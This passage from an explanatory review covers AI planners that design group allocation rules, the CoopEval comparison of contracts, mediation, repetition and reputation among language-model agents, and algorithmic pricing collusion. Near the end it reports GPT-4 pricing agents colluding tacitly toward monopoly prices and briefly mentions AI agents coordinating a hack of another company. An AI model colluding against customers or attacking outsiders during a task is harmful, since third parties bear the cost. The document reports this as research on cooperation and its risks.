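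In a test with 40 groups per rule, groups earned similar totals under the simple rule and the planner, and less under the proportional rule. Earnings were more equal under the simple rule than under the planner. The researchers then trained a second planner on 990 games and compared it with the simple rule, using 80 groups for each. Groups earned more in total under this planner, but their earnings were again more equal under the simple rule.

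Players clearly preferred the simple rule. They rated it fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. But Koster and colleagues had told players how the simple rule worked and deliberately described only the planner's goal, so players may have preferred having an explanation as much as the rule itself.

McKee and colleagues reduced their planner to an "encouragement" rule, a table of probabilities that depended only on the round and on whether each player had just cooperated. For example, the rule recommended breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector 4.8 per cent of the time in the first round and 72.2 per cent in the last. In 14 new groups, it raised cooperation about as much as the neural network had.

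So the simple rules did roughly as well with people as the planners they came from. The planner was most useful for finding them. Few people would have guessed that an allocator should stay almost purely proportional until its pool was about 90 per cent full, or that defectors should get cooperative neighbours. Once it has such a rule, the association may not need the network that discovered it, but it would still depend on the imitation players because the exponent came from them.

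The planner that Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained for the investment game was already fairly simple. They gave it no memory, so its rule depends only on the current round's contributions and can be plotted on a two-dimensional chart. It also could not record any individual's past behaviour.

### The networked pools of 2026

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, June 2026) models a network of 50 individuals. Each has a pool that it shares with its neighbours, so the pools overlap. An individual needs a minimum stock of resources to cooperate, and well-connected individuals need more. Equal allocation ended with almost no cooperation or resources. Proportional allocation kept about half the population cooperating but produced a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. On networks with a few highly connected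 members, the planner brought cooperation close to 100 per cent, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

The study tested only simulated individuals, which don't behave like people. Each one picks a neighbour at random and is more likely to copy it if it earned more. They can't resent an allocation as unfair or give up earnings to protest against it, as people facing extortionate programs did.

The planner also relied heavily on example rules. Without them, all eight training runs failed, and cooperation averaged 5 per cent. With the equal and proportional rules as examples, cooperation reached 61 per cent. To get seven of the eight runs to succeed, the researchers had to add a version of the pool-dependent rule from the 2025 study, which had already been tested with people, and train the planner to imitate the example rules at first.

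Oin and colleagues drew simple rules from this planner too. On uneven networks, the best rule is based on how many neighbours a pool's owner has. It protects poorly connected members from running out of resources, rewards those in the middle according to what they contribute, and redistributes from the most connected. The researchers report that this rule behaves much like the planner and holds up better when the network changes. A simulation can't show whether people would accept being treated differently because of their position in a network.

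### When a new rule changes behaviour

Imitation models learn how people behaved under old rules. A new rule may give people reasons to behave in ways the records don't contain, and a planner is likely to find rules that exploit the model's mistakes.

The common-pool study provides the best evidence on this question. Its imitation players predicted fairly accurately how much real groups would earn, how equally they would divide it and how long their pools would last. They also predicted that the pool-dependent rule would do about as well as the planner, although the training data contained no games under that rule. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third in 40 groups that played three games in a row under the second planner, but fell in another 40 groups under the proportional rule. If people had been learning to defeat the planner, earnings under it should have fallen.

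However, three games of about 27 rounds are still fairly short. The imitation players predicted that games under the first planner would last 271 rounds on average, far longer than anyone had played. The players could also only keep or return units. They couldn't form a coalition or hide what they had done, whereas a purchasing manager could do both and would have months to plan it.

Small stakes make this problem worse. Participants in the investment game earned at most £8 for 20 to 30 minutes, and those in the network game averaged $11.79. These payments depended on people's choices, and the stakes were the same under every rule compared, so the results are good evidence about which rule works better at that scale. But a £2 gain is too small to justify hiring a consultant to find a loophole. With a year's supply of parts at stake, some manufacturers would hire one, and the ranking of the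 rules could change.

### Who agreed to the rules?

Democratic AI has a stronger claim to legitimacy than the other two studies because its participants voted after trying both rules. But a majority can vote to take from a minority. The researchers acknowledge this and reply that disadvantaged players outnumber advantaged ones in their game, as is usually the case where incomes are unequal. They suggest adding protections for minorities, like those in constitutions, to the planner's objective.

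The first part of this reply applies only to their game. Even there, the head's best protection was the power to stop contributing, and the planner that favoured the tails too strongly failed because the head used it. A manufacturer that must buy from the same two suppliers can't withdraw so easily. If seven small manufacturers could outvote five large ones on every shortage, a planner trained to win votes might learn to keep the large ones waiting. The association would have to set a limit before training, such as a maximum delay for any member.

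A vote between two rules is also a narrow kind of consent. The researchers chose the alternatives and the measure of success, and decided that a machine should design one of the rules. The preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) shows that participants didn't know a machine was involved and saw only a "referee A" and a "referee B", each with its own colour and symbol. Koster and colleagues accept that people might have preferred a human referee if they had known, but add that people often trust AI with tasks that seem too complex for a person. Disclosure lowered cooperation in some of the games between people and programs, so researchers need to test separately how it affects a planner's authority.

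In the common-pool study, players rated the rule afterwards but had no say in it. McKee and colleagues let people refuse each recommendation, and argue that future studies could let them opt out of the planner altogether. They also ask who should direct and fund such systems. All three groups present their work as a way to develop rules, and Koster, Balaguer and colleagues explicitly reject an "AI government" that makes policy without people. That position is reasonable for a laboratory, but it leaves the association to decide who may approve, inspect and repeal a learned rule.

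### What a field test would need to show

If several trade associations agreed to take part, researchers could randomly assign some to a learned rule, some to a simple rule drawn from it, and the rest to a rule their members wrote themselves. The members' own rule is the most important comparison. Equal and proportional division are weak baselines because both have well-known faults that experienced members would probably try to correct.

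Before the test began, the researchers would publish their imitation models' predictions for each rule. If a learned rule succeeded but the predictions were wrong, the success might have been luck, and there would be little reason to trust the planner's next rule.

The test would have to continue long after people had got used to the rule. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) gave people who shared a resource a default amount to take. A modest default reduced what they took at first, but its effect wore off faster than that of a greedy default, so researchers who stopped the test early would have concluded that the modest default worked.

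The associations would also need members that use purchasing agents, ideally from several developers. The researchers would report what human buyers and agents each earned, because a rule could raise total earnings while agents free-ride on the people who respond to it. The learned rule could use only facts the association can check, whereas the planners in all three studies had exact data on every contribution or choice.

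Finally, members would be free to leave, and the researchers would keep counting the earnings of those who did. Otherwise a rule would look better as it drove out the manufacturers it treated worst.

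## Do cooperation mechanisms hold among capable self-interested agents?

A trade association could use a binding contract, or a public record of who forecast honestly, instead of a learned rule. Researchers have usually tested such mechanisms one at a time, in different games and with different agents, which makes the results hard to compare. Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval to compare several mechanisms in the same games with the same language models. The models came from four developers, just as separate manufacturers might use purchasing agents from different developers.

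### Six models and four dilemmas

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each one to maximise its own points. The prompts gave the payoffs in full but used neutral labels for the actions and didn't name the games. The models played four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as in the first section.
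- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides at the same moment whether to share the proceeds. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does.
- In the public goods game, three players can pay into a fund that multiplies contributions by 1.5 and divides them equally.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that amount. If not, whoever named the lower number gets 2 more than it, and the other gets 2 less than it. Two players who both name 5 get 5 each, but either could get 6 by naming 4. The same temptation applies at 4 and at 3, so selfish players end up at 2.

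Under repetition, the same players had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round, and they saw what had happened in the last three rounds. Under reputation, each player met new partners every round and saw their recent records. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or contract, all the players voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

The researchers ran each match-up three times and collected over 50,000 decisions. They rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what players get when everyone defects and 1 is what they get when everyone cooperates. An average of 1.77 points in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, becomes 0.77. The scores were:

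| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Reputation (partner's record) | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reputation (also earlier partners' records) | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
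| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

In CoopEval, the five newer models defected almost every time without a mechanism, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites two 2025 studies that found less cooperation among models trained to reason, but switching off reasoning wouldn't have solved the problem in CoopEval.

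In the two-player games, contracts and mediation scored about the same. Contracts did clearly better than the other mechanisms only in the three-player public goods game, where repetition did poorly. The three-player result matters for the twelve manufacturers because a player in a group can't withhold cooperation from one defector without also hurting the others.

A good contract can fail if each party expects the others to reject it, but this wasn't a serious problem here. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and the models accepted the winning contract even more often. Mediation lost points mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often didn't delegate to the mediator.

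However, a high average can hide large transfers between players. With contracts in the public goods game, players averaged 1.44 points, close to the 1.5 each would get from full cooperation. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have got if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude's result varied a lot between runs, but it suggests that a contract can raise a group's average score and still leave the owner of an agent that negotiates poorly worse off than with no contract.

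### When owners switch to better-paid models

These averages give all six models equal weight, but owners would probably abandon models that earned less than others. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory in which strategies that pay better become more common. The models start with equal shares of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, a program works out what each model earns against the current population and sets

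new share ∝ old share × e^(0.1 × average payoff)

Suppose two models have equal shares and one earns 1 point more. That model's share rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent after one step, and to 73 per cent after ten if its lead stays the same. But the lead often changes. A model that exploits others may do well at first, then fall behind as owners abandon the models it was exploiting. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen started with the second-highest payoff and finished with the second-lowest.

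Without a mechanism, this process made cooperation even rarer. GPT-4o died out, and the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With mechanisms, cooperation became more common, and the score rose to 0.99 under repetition and to almost exactly 1 under mediation and contracts. The researchers couldn't run the simulation for reputation because players changed partners every round, which left no table of what each pair of models earned together.

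This is encouraging because it addresses the main weakness of a shared objective, which is that self-interested owners have a reason to drop it. With these mechanisms, owners who chose the model with the highest payoff would end up with cooperative models. But the simulated owners could choose only among six general-purpose models. A real owner could train an agent to exploit the others, as Piche and colleagues trained one to exploit a fixed language model. Tewolde and colleagues leave open whether the mechanisms would withstand such agents.

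### Why cooperation is possible but not certain

In theory, all these mechanisms can support full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the one-shot game, such as mutual defection, then under each mechanism there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium (one without empty threats) that gives the players the payoffs of the preferred outcome. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough probability of another round, and reputation needs complete records, including those of earlier partners.

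In the proof, the players follow a plan that leads to the better outcome, and if anyone departs from it, they all fall back on the original equilibrium. Under repetition, this plan is grim trigger, with the probability of another round in place of the discount factor. In the prisoner's dilemma, that probability therefore has to be at least one half, and CoopEval used 0.8. At 0.8, a defector gains 1 but can expect to lose 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or 1.95, even if partners punish the defection for only three rounds.

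But universal defection is still an equilibrium under every mechanism, because no one gains by cooperating alone. The theorem therefore shows only that selfish agents can cooperate.

### Why reputation did badly

Reputation is supposed to replace reciprocity when the same parties seldom meet twice. If a buyer exaggerates its forecasts this month, the buyers it deals with next month can see this and respond. However, judging a record is harder than remembering how a partner behaved. Suppose A exploits B, and C then defects against A to punish it. When D meets C, it sees a defection on C's record, but it can't tell whether C was exploiting someone or punishing a defector unless it can also see A's record.

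The theorem solves this with a rule that everyone begins in good standing and loses it only by defecting against a partner in good standing. C keeps its good standing, so D cooperates with C. To apply the rule, D needs A's record, the records of A's earlier partners, and so on back to the first round.

CoopEval tested a version of reputation with these additional records, limited to the last three rounds, and the models cooperated less than with the simpler version. Tewolde suggests that the extra information became clutter. Contracts and mediators show the model the new incentives directly, while under reputation it must interpret a history and predict what others will conclude from it. The models' explanations for their choices mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58 per cent of cases under reputation, far more often than under any other mechanism.

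The models also had no way to agree on what counted as good behaviour. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, all the models except the two Geminis defected at least half the time. In later rounds, the models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had just defected, so early defection could spread quickly.

A partner's good record didn't increase cooperation much either. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. But partners lacked records only in the first round, so cooperation may just have fallen over time.

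Tewolde and colleagues also report that reputation tended to work better when another round was less likely, although a good record should be less valuable in that case. They tested this only in the prisoner's dilemma, and the pattern was uneven. With the fuller records, average payoffs were 1.47, 1.36 and 1.41 when the probability of another round was 70, 80 and 90 per cent. The safer conclusion is that the models weren't responding closely to the value of future rounds.

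These results don't show that reputation is a poor mechanism in general. Tewolde points out that CoopEval compares particular versions of each mechanism, and that a version with an explicit social norm might do better. For example, the trade association could work out and publish each buyer's standing, so that the agents wouldn't have to interpret the records.

### Unfamiliar partners and open conversation

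CoopEval uses very simple games, in which each player makes one choice at a time from at most four options and knows all the payoffs. In a real market, an agent may first have to work out what cooperation would involve. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and no people took part.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes the 2024 Concordia Contest, which tested this ability. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for five kinds of text-based social situation. In one, workers decide whether to strike for higher wages, but those who keep working still earn their pay. In another, two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance. The others involve haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends and competing in a reality show.

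Every team had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, but could write software around it for tasks such as memory and calculation. The organisers tested the agents in 14 scenarios that the teams hadn't seen. In some, copies of the submitted agent made up most of the group, while in others it joined a group of agents with different habits, which is closer to joining an existing market.

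The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), and only five did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Some teams reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios, so their agents may have been fitted too closely to them.

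Smith and colleagues used a different scale from CoopEval, so the scores aren't comparable. We can also learn little about 2026 models from their results, because every agent ran on the same small model. Still, the results suggest that an agent can fail even when cooperation would benefit it, because it loses track of its goal or can't persuade anyone to join in. A contract that corrects bad incentives wouldn't fix these failures.

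Researchers have also studied language models in longer simulations where they share a resource. Tewolde and colleagues, who cite one such simulation by Piatti and colleagues (2024), name games with many steps as a next test for the mechanisms. Contracts have already worked in two such games, Harvest and Cleanup, but Christoffersen and colleagues trained their agents for those games, so the result doesn't show that a general-purpose model would write good contracts there.

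### Who provides identity, records and enforcement?

In CoopEval, the software running the games identified every player, kept accurate records and made every payment. The manufacturers would need someone to do all of this for their purchasing agents.

A record matters only if an owner cannot escape it by renaming its agent. Suppose other buyers cooperate with newcomers, and registering a new name costs F. An owner that defects every round and re-registers each time gets 3 − F per round in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 2 for cooperating. A fee above 1 removes the incentive, and honest owners pay it only once. The association could also attach the record to the company instead of the agent, so that it survives a change of agent, although it might then be of little use in predicting how the new agent would behave.

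Agents may also rely on signals that mean little. In a follow-up study described by Tewolde, language models received a score for how similar their partner was to them. They generally cooperated more when the score was high, but whether the score was random or based on a meaningful comparison made little difference. A seller of purchasing agents could exploit this by advertising a false similarity score.

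Someone also has to decide what goes into the records. The suppliers could report what each buyer forecast and ordered, but they might protect their largest customers. If a buyer said it had exaggerated only to punish another, the association would have to judge the dispute before updating either record.

Contracts depend on enforcement, which is never perfect. Suppose a contract fines a player p for defecting. An arbitrator catches a share q of defections but also wrongly fines a share e of cooperators. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting brings an extra 1, so the fine works only if

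(q − e) × p > 1

With perfect enforcement, any fine above 1 is enough to deter defection. If the arbitrator catches 70 per cent of defections and wrongly fines 10 per cent of cooperators, the fine has to exceed 1.67. The arbitrator might catch only 20 per cent of hidden exaggeration, and with the same rate of mistaken fines, the fine would have to exceed 10. An honest buyer would then lose at least 1 per round on average to mistaken fines, as much as it gains from mutual cooperation, unless the association returned the money to its members. Better evidence about what each factory needed would help more than a higher fine.

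Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card", similar to the documents that AI companies release with their models. It would describe what the mechanism needs, what its designers have proved about it, how it performed in tests and how it failed. For a contract between purchasing agents, the card should give the error rates at which the contract stops working.

### Cooperation at other people's expense

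The manufacturers could also use the same registry and contracts to hold down what they pay the suppliers. All twelve manufacturers might gain, and this would look like successful cooperation in an experiment that measured only their earnings.

CoopEval has this problem in one of its own games, the traveler's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues describe the game as two sellers setting prices, where the seller with the lower price wins customers and full cooperation means both charge the highest price. The models saw only numbers and had no reason to think of customers, but in the sellers' version, a mechanism that scores 1 would be a successful price-fixing scheme. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion.

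Learning algorithms can collude without any such mechanism. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which sellers using Q-learning consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one seller cut its price, the others punished it for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents also maintained cooperation in Coins through limited punishment followed by forgiveness.

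These sellers needed long and costly training, so it was unclear whether companies would use them. Language models don't have this drawback. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. They instructed each agent to maximise its owner's long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or that the competitor was a machine. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

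Prices settled above the competitive level under both sets of instructions. One set mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The other, which repeated that the agent should protect profits, led to higher prices and to total profits close to those of a monopoly. A company could therefore cause collusion with instructions that look harmless. An August 2026 version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

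Fish and colleagues also looked for the cause of the high prices by going back to earlier points in the games and replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Such sentences were rare in the agents' own notes, so fear of price wars probably isn't the whole explanation. Agents also tended to respond to a competitor's price cut with lower prices for several periods, which fits a pattern of reward and punishment.

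The demand formula in this study shows how much outsiders can lose. With a production cost of 1, two competing sellers would each charge about 1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92. Moving from the first price to the second changes each side's gains as follows:

| | Competitive prices | Monopoly prices |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' profit | 45 | 67 |
| Customers' benefit | 72 | 33 |
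| Total | 116 | 100 |

Customers' benefit here is the value they get from the products minus what they pay. The sellers gain about 23 and the customers lose about 39, so cooperation between the sellers lowers social welfare. The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.

Some harms to outsiders are more direct. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR examined an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of another company.

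A mechanism that makes cooperation easier can be useful or dangerous, depending on who is affected. Preventing agents from communicating wouldn't be enough to stop collusion, because the pricing agents colluded without exchanging messages. The association could require members to disclose their agents' instructions, but the pricing experiment suggests that a regulator would also need to test how the agents behave together.

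### The same comparison with people and unreliable enforcement

Researchers could test whether the mechanisms would work for the manufacturers by repeating CoopEval with mixed groups of people and current models from several developers. Each agent would play for a person who kept its earnings. Some groups would keep the same partners and others would change partners every round, to test whether people use reputation better than the models did.

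They would also vary how reliably the rules were enforced. In the prisoner's dilemma, they could offer a contract with a fine of 1.5 for defecting and tell players that the fine would apply to 100, 80 or 60 per cent of defections. The expected fines would be 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9. A player who cared only about average earnings would cooperate in the first two cases and defect in the third. If cooperation collapsed at 80 per cent, contracts would need more reliable enforcement than the theory implies. The reputation records would contain a known share of errors for the same reason.

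Some groups would include an agent trained to exploit the mechanism, because the existing comparison can't show what happens when an owner builds one. The researchers would report what each owner earned after registration and enforcement costs. In some games, cooperation would harm a bystander more than it benefited the players. The researchers would count a mechanism as a failure if it increased cooperation in those games.
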